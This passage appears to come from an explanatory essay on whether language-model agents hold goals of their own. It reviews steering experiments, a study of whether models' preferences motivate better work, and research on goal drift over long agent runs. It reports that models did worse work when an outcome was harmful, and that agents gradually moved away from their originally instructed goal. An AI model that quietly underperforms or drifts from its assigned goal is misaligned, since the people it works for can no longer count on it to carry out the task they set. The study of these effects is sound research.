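As with Arghal and colleagues' probe, the information might be present without affecting the choice. In WebShop, matching the words of a product to the instruction also worked well, so the probe may have detected little more than word overlap. Luo and colleagues therefore tried to change the choice. They measured how the model's internal activity usually differs between better and worse options, and added that difference while the model was running. This raised the larger Qwen model's average WebShop score from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. Adjusting the activity along the probe's own direction had weaker and less consistent effects.

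This result favours the view that the model already has the ability rather than getting it from the prompt, since the researchers improved its choices without teaching it anything about shopping. But the result also counts against saying that the unmodified system reliably pursues its goal, because a system moved by reasons should usually act on the best reason it has. The experiment doesn't address whose goal it is, because Luo and colleagues defined a good action by the instruction in the prompt.

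### Whose goal is it?

If models have goals of their own, they should work harder for outcomes they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. The choices were consistent enough that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94.4% of the others.

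Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome each prompt had offered. The table leaves out ties. Each of the 28 cells is one model on one type of task.

| What the prompt contained | Compared with | Share of pairs it won (%) | Cells with a clear improvement |
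|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranked high | An outcome it ranked low | 51.2 | 0 |
| An appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8 | 25 |
| "World-class" at the task | "Skilled" at the task | 61.2 | 10 |
| A harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5 | not applicable |

A direct appeal improved the models' work, which shows they could do better, but the prospect of a preferred outcome did not improve it. This favours the view that the goal comes from the prompt. The effect of calling the model "world-class" also fits Andreas's account, in which the prompt determines what kind of writer the model imitates.

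But the experiment doesn't rule out that a model has goals of its own. A model may treat a promised donation as part of a fictional scenario. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, even though no instruction asked for that. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, so training can produce something that behaves like the model's own aversion. The tasks also didn't involve a loop, and an agent that acts over many steps might respond differently.

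Another test is whether a goal changes during a long run. If the goal exists only as text in the context, later text should be able to weaken it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes agents that received a goal in their first instructions and then worked through up to 140,000 tokens, sometimes under pressure to adopt a competing goal. At the end, the researchers asked the agents what their goal was. The longer an agent had worked on intermediate aims, the further its stated goal had moved from the original, and its actions had usually shifted too. Without the added pressure, agents that drifted nearly always named a mixture of the original and competing goals instead of the competing goal alone.

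The role-play account would predict this drift, since a long record of someone pursuing another aim is evidence about what that person wants. The prompt's goal evidently competes with everything that comes after it. But people on long projects also lose sight of why they started, so drift alone doesn't prove that an agent never had a goal.

### Teaching a task or pointing to one

*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* also tests whether a model learns anything from the examples in its prompt. OpenAI's researchers had presented GPT-3 as a model that learns new tasks from a few examples. But ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, and the paper argues that the examples mostly determine which of its existing abilities the model uses.

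In the main test, a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights translated French into English. It scored 27.9 with ten examples in OpenAI's format, and 33.3 with no examples and only the labels "French:" and "English:" before the two sentences. Adding one example to this simple prompt lowered the score to 27.6, because GPT-3 tended to treat the example as part of a continuing story. The evidence is limited to one task, and OpenAI got a higher score, 38.3, with 64 examples. Many examples do seem to help, though perhaps only by making the task clearer.

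An agent's prompt has to do more than a translation prompt. Natbot's prompt supplied a new command format but otherwise relied on what GPT-3 had already learned about websites.

The best comparison comes from Yao and colleagues, who tested ReAct by giving the same kind of prompt to models of different sizes. The examples in the prompt showed every version of PaLM how to search Wikipedia, but the smaller versions needed further training before they could use those examples well.
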